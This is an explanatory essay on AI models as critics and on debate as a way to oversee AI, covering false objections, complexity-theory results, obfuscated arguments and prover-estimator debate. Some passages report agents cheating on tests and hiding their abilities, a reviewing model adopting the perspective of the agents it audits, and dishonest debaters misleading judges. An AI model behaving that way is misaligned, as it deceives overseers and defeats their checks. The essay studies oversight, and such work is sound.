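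Giving a model an actual counterargument is no safer than challenging it without one if the model then has to judge the argument. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models by showing them arguments against their own answers. The rate at which they abandoned correct answers varied widely, even between models with similar accuracy, and telling a model that it had written the counterargument itself was enough to raise the rate. This is a problem for a user who asks a chatbot to argue against its answer and then decide which side is right.

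### Asking a model to find flaws

A user can instead ask a model to criticise the user's own work or another model's. Researchers first developed model-written critiques to help human raters. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, which caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

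Newer models still report flaws that don't exist, and a user can cause this without meaning to. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied models that keep notes about a user between conversations. In some conversations, the user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. The model could write a note about this, and it then evaluated 40 sound arguments in a new session.

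Without notes, the five Claude models asserted flaws in at most 4% of these arguments. With notes, four of the five did so in 46% to 65%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect, though neither request concerned the work under review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions with the kindness notes and 22% without them.

Requests for more detail can also produce false objections. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave older models a programming task and a piece of code, and asked whether the code met the requirement. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 120 when it also had to explain and fix any fault. It accepted fewer faulty programs with the longer request, but it had accepted only four with the shorter one.

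Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the five models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of them, the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example on which it would fail. In another 14%, they invented a requirement. The models rarely complained about style or speed, so a user could not have spotted most of the false objections by looking for trivial complaints.

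One possible cause is that the models had to give their verdict before their reasons. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Asking for the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 points for three of the weaker reviewers. Telling them to trace the logic step by step but still give the verdict first did not help. Models rarely changed a verdict once they had given it, even when their later reasoning contradicted it. For example, Gemma 4 declared a faulty design correct and then explained that it was buggy.

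An invented flaw is more serious in some fields than in others. *PRISM* (2026) compared systems that write peer reviews of scientific papers. The most thorough system found 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviewers found 31%. About 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented, compared with about 16.2% for another system. None of the systems invented a critical flaw.

Results have been worse in security research. The software project curl stopped offering rewards for vulnerability reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). In that study, more than 80 AI agents, including some told to refute the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

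### What an objection is worth

Even if a critic catches nearly every error, its objections give the judge little information if it objects to right answers almost as often. For example, a critic might object to 98% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. Given 100 answers of each kind, it would object to 193, of which 98 are wrong. A judge who thought an answer had a 50% chance of being wrong should raise that estimate only to 98 / 193, or 50.8%, after an objection. The likelihood ratio of the objection is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03.

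This critic's acceptance of an answer would be more informative than its objections. It accepts five right answers and two wrong ones, so an answer it accepts has a 71% chance of being right. But it accepts only those seven answers out of 200.

Mahmud's results allow the same calculation for real models. The benchmark has 114 pairs of chip designs, each with one correct and one faulty design, and the reviewer sees one design at a time. The last column below gives the result if one design in ten were faulty, which might be closer to ordinary use than the benchmark's one in two.

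| Critic | Objects to faulty designs | Objects to correct designs | Likelihood ratio of an objection | Chance that a design is faulty after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary critic | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.7 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 3.3 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% | 19 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 55 | 86% |

All four models catch at least 96% of the faults, so a test that counted only missed faults would rate them about equally. They differ in how often they object to correct work. The figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 is imprecise because it rests on only two false objections, but objections from some current models clearly deserve far more weight than objections from others.

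These rates also depend on the request. In Jin and Chen's experiment, GPT-4o's rejections were less informative when it had to explain and repair the fault as well as give a verdict. Their likelihood ratio was about 1.4, compared with about 3.7 when it only answered yes or no.

A judge can still learn from a critic that objects to nearly every answer by checking the content of each objection. Suppose the judge investigates all 193 objections from the imaginary critic, finds that 70 of the 98 against wrong answers hold up, and mistakenly accepts 5 of the 95 against right answers. An objection that holds up then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, which raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to 93%. If the objection fails the check, the chance falls to 24%. Nearly all of this information comes from the judge's check, because the critic objects to right answers almost as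 often as wrong ones.

A model can reach a correct verdict through a false objection. Mahmud audited 1,309 cases in which a model had rightly called a design faulty, and in 94% it had named the real fault. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. For the other designs it flagged, anyone following its advice would have repaired the wrong thing or had no clear idea what to repair.

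### What to put in the request

The critic should be independent of whoever produced the answer. At a minimum, that means a new conversation with no stored notes about the user, because Liang and colleagues' models carried a user's old complaints into unrelated work. Initially withholding the first model's account of its reasoning also helps. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote a warning from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of other AI agents' behaviour, the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

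It is also best to leave out the user's own opinion and any mention of an impressive source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models pushed back less against a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. They also pushed back less when the user was asking for information than when the user asked them to verify the statement. When they did object, they mixed the objection with agreement, which could hide it. Asking a model to verify a claim and give a separate verdict avoids some of these problems.

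Asking the same model several times adds little independent judgment. Mahmud drew five verdicts per design from three commercial models. All five agreed for 93–94% of the designs, so a majority vote did not raise accuracy. One critic may be enough, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a debate.

The request should also allow the critic to find nothing wrong. "Find the flaw in this argument" presupposes a flaw. Kenton and colleagues' instruction to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws is a better model. The request should still call for careful checking. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in papers and found that two older models missed most of them when asked for an ordinary review. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the content roughly doubled the number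 they caught.

Wording can help only up to a point, because a critic that raises more doubts will usually raise more false ones. Hall and Thompson saw this when they used AI models to look for misconduct in the records of other agents. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the records without misconduct, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tests and about 80% of the cases in which an agent had hidden its abilities. Catching the rest meant reading through many more false alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on whether a missed error does more harm than a wasted check.

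Finally, the request should require a specific claim that the user can check, which could be an input that makes a program give the wrong output or, for a historical argument, a passage in a named document. Nearly half of the false objections in Jin and Chen's study alleged a general error of logic, so asking for a failing example would have given the user a way to test many of them. The OpenSSL case shows why agreement among critics can't replace such a test, which is needed even more when the critics are trained to win.

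*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI critics in economic theory, recommends treating each objection as a lead to follow up and warns that a critic's failure to break a claim does not prove the claim correct. For the conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, the organiser could ask a fresh model: "Check this timetable for conflicts. If you find one, give the two sessions, the room or speaker they share, and the time they overlap. If you find none, say so and list which rooms and speakers you checked." The organiser can confirm a reported conflict by looking up two entries, or fall back on random checks if the model reports none.

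## How could a debate let a judge check claims beyond its own ability?

Computer scientists have known for decades that a weak checker can sometimes verify work it could never have done. Irving and colleagues applied this idea to AI through a game with five steps:

1. Two debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
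5. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" suggests telling the judge that the winner is the debater who "said the most useful true thing". In the intended version, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments and ignoring the rest. Competitive debating penalises ignoring arguments, but this kind of debate must allow it to follow a single path through the tree of arguments.

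Irving and colleagues' central claim, which the holiday debate assumes, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own.

In some games, debate does not help the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models two opposed debaters who can say anything without penalty, and proves that even the best possible judge makes as many errors with the debate as without it. A refutation therefore has to end in something the judge can check.

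### From checking an answer to refereeing an argument

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, describes what such a judge can achieve. In this theory, a method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. For an input of 1,000 items, a method whose number of steps is the square of the input size needs a million steps, while one that doubles its work with every extra item would need a number of steps with 302 digits.

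P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast. NP is the class for which a computer can check a "yes" fast, given the right evidence, called a witness. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if somebody names such a group, anyone can confirm it by checking that all 44,850 pairs are friends.

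PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who should win a board game with a limited number of turns. The computer may have to try a huge number of games, but it only has to store the one it is currently trying.

A debate lets a fast (polynomial-time) judge answer questions in PSPACE, rather than only those in P. In the table below, H is the judge's fast check, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

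| What the judge hears | A question it can settle | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | Are these 300 people all friends? | H(q) | P |
| One statement from Alice | Does any group of 300 mutual friends exist? | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice's statement and Bob's reply | Does the largest such group have exactly 300 people? | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating statements | Can the first player force a win in turn-limited Go? | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) | PSPACE |

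The third row shows what an opponent adds. Alice can prove that a group of 300 exists by naming it, but nobody knows a short proof that no group of 301 exists. In a debate, Alice names her 300 people and Bob tries to name 301. If Bob would find a larger group whenever there is one, his failure shows that there isn't one, and the judge only has to look up pairs.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, perfect debaters can lead a fast judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. The proof is short because earlier theorists had already shown that every PSPACE problem can be written as the game in the last row, with two players and a fast referee.

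Theorists expect the higher classes to contain problems that the lower ones do not, although whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, the judge's ability need not limit what a debate can settle.

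### Counting primes by halving the range

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a question about prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. A judge wants to know how many primes there are in a long range of numbers, and can test one number but doesn't have time to test them all.

As a small example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to say how many are in each half of the range. Bob then says which half she has got wrong, and she has to split that half's count in the same way.

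| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks this, finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and decides for Bob.

Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she could not have removed it. Her two counts must add up to her previous total, so if that total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. If she had said six and divided her counts honestly, Bob would have ended on a true claim whichever halves he disputed.

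It takes 40 halvings to narrow a range of a trillion numbers to one, so the judge checks 40 sums and tests one number. The same method works for a long simulation, such as a model of a physical process, if the judge can check a single step. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob disputes one half, and they keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about one step.

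### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A judge can read even less if Alice writes out all her work at the start. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict.

Suppose a computation has a million steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice publishes the result of every step, and Bob gives the number of a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 for Bob's number and three from Alice's work, which are the result of that step and its two inputs. In general, for a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

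The judge cannot do much better. Each bit read can at most double the number of places where the judge might look next, so a judge who reads fewer than about 20 bits cannot reach every part of a million-bit input. If every part can affect the answer, the judge would miss some errors. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

The main theorem is that a judge that reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input size, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE plus a fixed table of advice for each input size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is the right order of magnitude, but the exact number depends on the length of the computation the judge would otherwise perform. For a computation of a trillion steps, the formula gives 43.

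These figures count bits, but a person may need to read several pages to judge one sentence of a legal argument. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They first trained a neural network, the judge, to name a digit from six of its inked pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time. A judge trained on four pixels was right 48.2% of the time.

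Two debaters then saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six (or four). A search program, not a trained model, chose each pixel by trying out 10,000 continuations and seeing how the judge would respond.

| Condition | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
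| Debate, liar may switch to another wrong digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar commits to one wrong digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues emphasise the result in the bottom row, but those debates differed from the test of the judge alone in two ways. The judge alone chose among ten digits, while the judge in the debates had the easier task of choosing between the two digits that the debaters had named. The scoring was harder on the honest debater, however, because the program played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and credited the honest debater with the image only if every lie failed. The middle row is closer to a fair comparison, because the judge again chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. Debate added 15 percentage points in that row with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

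Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of preventing a liar from changing its story. With four pixels, this commitment raised the honest debater's success rate by more than 25 points.

The experiment also shows how a rule about evidence can favour the dishonest debater. Most successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

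The pixel experiment is weak evidence about debates in words. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, and the judge lacked information but did not have to follow an argument. The experimenters also chose which debater would be honest, so they tested whether honesty wins, not whether a model would learn during training that it does.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate in words whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel. In informal games, they found it extremely difficult to lie. If Alice misdescribes the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win. The judge can therefore accept her description of any pixel he leaves hidden, so a single permitted reveal can deter lies about many pixels.

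### When telling the truth is not the winning strategy

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled debates in which debaters can reveal facts but cannot make broader claims for their opponent to attack. Both debaters know every fact. Each gives an answer from 0 to 1, and they take turns revealing N facts each. The judge could check any fact, so debaters gain nothing by lying about one. The judge updates its belief correctly after each fact but ignores why the debater chose it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

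The debate reaches the right answer if that answer depends on N facts or fewer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With even one more fact, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

For example, suppose a judge must decide whether all four machines in a workshop passed inspection. They did, but the judge starts out giving each machine only a 10% chance of having passed. Each debater can present three reports. The honest debater uses them to show that three machines passed, which leaves the judge thinking there is a 10% chance that all four did. The other debater therefore wins, even though it has no evidence and talks about something else. The honest debater would have won if it had been able to present a fourth report.

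In other debates, the verdict depends on who speaks last. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of machines failed, and the judge thinks failures are rare. If every machine failed, the first report of a failure makes the judge nearly sure the number is odd, the second makes it nearly sure the number is even, and so on until the debate ends.

A dishonest debater can also waste its opponent's turns. It might object that the inspector's licence had expired, which would void the inspection, and the honest debater would have to use a turn to show that the inspector had an extension. The judge would then be no closer to a decision, with one fewer turn left for the evidence that matters. Kovařík and Carey show that some objections take several turns to answer.

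When a debate is about independent pieces of evidence, the order of speaking makes no difference, but a short debate still favours a side with one strong point over a side with many weak ones. Suppose that ten facts each favour the right answer with a likelihood ratio of 2, one fact favours the wrong answer with a ratio of 8, and the judge starts at even odds. All eleven facts together make the odds 1,024 to 8, or about 99% for the right answer. If each side can present only three facts, the honest debater reaches 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the other debater reaches 8 with a single fact, and the judge ends up at 50%.

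A better rule for choosing the winner might help the judge. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study such rules in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, using a model where the truth limits which arguments each side can make. In one case, a politician hearing two economists designs the debate to reveal which of them has more examples to draw on.

Kovařík and Carey's model also provides a warning sign that does not require knowing the right answer. If both debaters play as well as possible and swapping their order changes the judge's final belief from 0.2 to 0.7, at least one of the answers they could rationally give is at least 0.25 from the truth. The four-pixel MNIST game without commitment would have shown this warning sign, since the honest debater won 51.0% of the time going first and 68.4% going second.

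Many of these failures arise because the dishonest debater never has to say anything specific. The workshop debate could require anyone who denies that all the machines passed to name one that failed. The honest debater would then need only that machine's report. Broad claims let a debate about a trillion numbers end after 40 halvings, because each of Alice's counts covers a whole range and Bob needs to attack only one at a time. If the debaters could only reveal whether single numbers were prime, they might need a trillion turns. Kovařík and Carey themselves expect such high-level claims to be critical to debate's success.

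Some questions will take too long to settle in any practical debate. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that the question cannot be settled in the time allowed, and win if it can justify that claim. If a debate about a board game is limited to 100 moves, Alice could say that the game lasts longer than that and then try to prolong it, while Bob tries to win sooner.

### The work that an honest debater has to do

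The prime-counting debate is easy for the judge but hard for Bob, who has to know which of Alice's counts is false. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate needs only about 330 halvings. But the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the size of the range, or about 10⁵⁰, which no computer could carry out. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the false part of an argument may take far more computation than producing the argument did. An honest debater can then lose because it cannot find the false part in time.

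*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this problem for a narrower class of questions. In doubly-efficient debate, both the judge and the honest debater must work fast. The honest debater should not need much more computation than solving the problem directly would, and its strategy must succeed even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

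Their protocols apply to any procedure that a computer could follow in a reasonable number of steps, T, some of which require human judgment. They treat that judgment as a black box, which anyone can consult without seeing how it works. In the simplest protocol, Alice carries out the whole procedure and writes down every step, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a mistake by going through the steps himself, which takes about as long as carrying out the procedure.

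The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. This would be impractical with people, but a developer can run a language model again with the earlier messages removed. A debater that lies then has to keep its answers consistent without knowing what its other copies have said.

People do not always give the same judgment, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem for judgments that vary at random. It depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the procedure is. If no judgment's chance of being "yes" changes by more than one percentage point, the chance that the whole procedure answers "yes" must change by less than K points. Leaving out constant factors, and writing l for the length of a question put to a person, the two theorems guarantee the following:

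| | Judgments never vary | Judgments vary at random |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | T log T | K²T log T |
| Judge's work | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Human judgments needed | a fixed number | K² |
| How often the honest debater wins | always | at least 60% of the time |

A 60% success rate is enough because the judge can repeat the debate. If the repetitions are independent, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

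Random steps give a dishonest debater a way to cheat, which Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 but did not fix. If Alice simulates 20 coin tosses and reports all heads, no single toss looks suspicious, although the chance of that series is about one in a million. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states only the probability of each outcome. Each side then contributes a random number, and the two numbers together determine the outcome, so neither side can choose it.

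Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three in four people would agree it is flawed. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters judge only that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. In an extension of the theorem, Alice may also devise the plan for the review if she gives a justification that people could check.

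The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the procedure, but it can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments on the disputed step, because the judge has to detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than needed in practice, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. A more basic limit is that the protocol saves human effort only if the procedure's sensitivity, K, is well below the square root of its length, T. It therefore does not save effort on arguments where one slightly wrong judgment among thousands could reverse the conclusion.

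The theorems also require debaters who can predict human judgments very accurately. The theorems still hold when people disagree at random, but they do not cover questions on which people are systematically wrong.

### Whether the judge needs a second debater

A judge does not need two debaters to check answers to problems with a precise mathematical definition. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking one untrusted prover the right random questions. That theorem fails when the computation includes a black box such as human judgment, but the corresponding theorem for debate still holds, which is the main theoretical reason for adding an opponent.

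Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its answer would stay the same even if a small share of the judgments were wrong. A false answer then requires many false judgments, so the judge can catch a false judgment by checking a random sample.

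Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the work this takes by letting the judge return the model to an earlier state and ask it a different question, so that the model cannot adapt its answers to questions it has already been asked. They tested the method with a newly trained copy of the MNIST judge. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million six-pixel views of one image, and the verifier had to check only about 80 of them. The vote was unusually robust, because reversing it typically required changing about 30% of the answers. When every step in a long chain of reasoning has to be right, there is no such margin, and the judge still needs an opponent who can find the faulty step.

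Doubly-efficient debate provides such an opponent only when the reasoning fits into a written record that people could check in full with enough time. Without such a record, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many plausible steps that neither side can find the faulty one. Researchers have since designed protocols for this case, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

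## What if a false argument is too large to find the flaw in?

Researchers first encountered obfuscated arguments in debates between people. In 2019, a team at OpenAI had debaters argue about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that the team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

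One debate was about whether water would squirt further from one of two pipes. Elizabeth Barnes, who was playing both sides, knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. To defend the wrong answer, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing water has lower pressure. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

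The team wanted each debate to come down to one small claim, because a judge who is new to a subject may be unable to weigh two large arguments about it. So the team did not want the judge to weigh the perpetual motion argument against the Bernoulli argument.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

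### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice says that a bridge design is safe and supports this with a 1,000-step calculation in which every step must be right. One step is wrong, but neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob has seen many similar designs and is sure that this one is unsafe. The judge has time to check only one step.

If Bob picks a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. Halving the calculation, as he did with Alice's prime counts, does not help, because he no longer knows which count is false. He has to guess which half contains the error ten times in a row, and his chance of guessing right every time is again about 1 in 1,000. Bob would need about 3,000 such debates for a 95% chance of finding the false step, which is more effort than the judge would need to check all 1,000 steps.

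The judge also learns almost nothing when the chosen step is right. The step is always right if the calculation is sound, and it is right 99.9% of the time if one step is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.999, or about 1.001.

Now suppose the design is safe and all 1,000 steps are right, but Bob falsely says he is sure there is an error somewhere. The judge hears the same two speeches as before and again sees a correct step. Alice wins with the false calculation if the rules let a long argument stand until the opponent finds an error, but she loses with the true one if they reject every long argument.

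Rejecting all long arguments would mean rejecting some true conclusions, because not every true conclusion has a short argument. An expert often reaches a conclusion quickly using concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and spelling these out takes many steps. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about physics, one already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. Even greater certainty about each claim can be too little for a long argument, since a judge who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only 37% sure that they are all right.

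### Building an argument with a hidden flaw

A dishonest debater does not need to know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can then defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way. She chooses supporting statements that are certain to be true if the assertion is true, and have an even chance of being true if it is false. This keeps the number of false claims at one. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, each equally likely to be the false one.

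Barnes and Christiano also give an example from arithmetic. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can factor it in a practical amount of time. Alice can still claim that it is prime by asserting that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these assertions is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number.

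They doubt this example would fool a judge. Bob could explain that checking the proof behind the fast test is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find an error in that proof counts for more than his failure to find a factor. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell the dishonest arguments from the honest ones.

### What cross-examination repaired

The OpenAI team had already dealt with a different trick, in which a debater changes the meaning of a phrase. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but this does not make the tub overflow. An increase in the water displaced by the ice and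 air together would, but there is no such increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch.

Cross-examination prevents this. The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent, saved just after the opponent made the iceberg argument, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack. If it says the term means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflowing. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

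The team designed two substitutes for use in debates between people. In one, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question. In the other, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may return to the earlier round and continue from there.

In theory, cross-examination extends the range of problems a fast judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. But this again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power.

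Cross-examination works against a debater who changes the story, but it does not expose the flaw in Alice's bridge calculation, because every copy of her gives the same answer about every step. If Bob asks which step is wrong, she can truthfully reply that she does not know.

### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the error, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his estimates are wrong:

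1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. A scoring rule works out what these probabilities imply about the whole claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
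5. Alice picks the part where she thinks Bob's probability is most wrong, and the process repeats with that part as the claim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the rule scores Bob's probability against that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if Bob's first probability favours her answer. The stakes rise every round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late more than recovers her earlier losses.

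For example, suppose Alice splits the bridge calculation into ten sections, one of which is false, and a person can judge any one section. Bob says the whole calculation is wrong because exactly one section is false, and that each section is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each section a 90% chance of being right, which is consistent with his claim that the whole calculation is wrong.

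Alice has to pick a section and bet against the 90%. If she bets that it is too low, nine times in ten the correct figure is 100% and she gains 0.1. One time in ten she has picked the false section and loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero, so she can't profit unless she can locate the false section.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving compare Bob to someone reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer can reasonably expect many bugs without knowing where they are.

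If Alice did know which section was false, she could bet that 90% was too high for that section and gain 0.9. Irving explained in the comments under the post that the method therefore requires Bob to know whatever Alice knows. This is plausible if they are copies of one model, but not if Alice is the stronger model.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and let ρ (rho) measure how easily small errors in the parts can overturn the whole.

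If Alice can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that ρ is low enough for the rules, then she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. This guarantee is called completeness.

The other half, soundness, limits what Alice can earn by lying. For every strategy she might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η

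where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and two splits, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. An Alice who is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.009 plus the margin. Training that raises her reward should therefore make her answers more accurate.

Bob's work grows only moderately with Alice's but exponentially with the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, his work includes a factor of about a billion, so Alice has to split claims into a few parts at a time.

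The theorem also proves only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs it with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Training would have to produce the strategy some other way.

### When the argument must be stable

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

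For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 published studies support it. The last column below shows the greatest possible chance of overturning the conclusion if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Greatest chance of overturning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | about 4 | about 4% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 | 50% |
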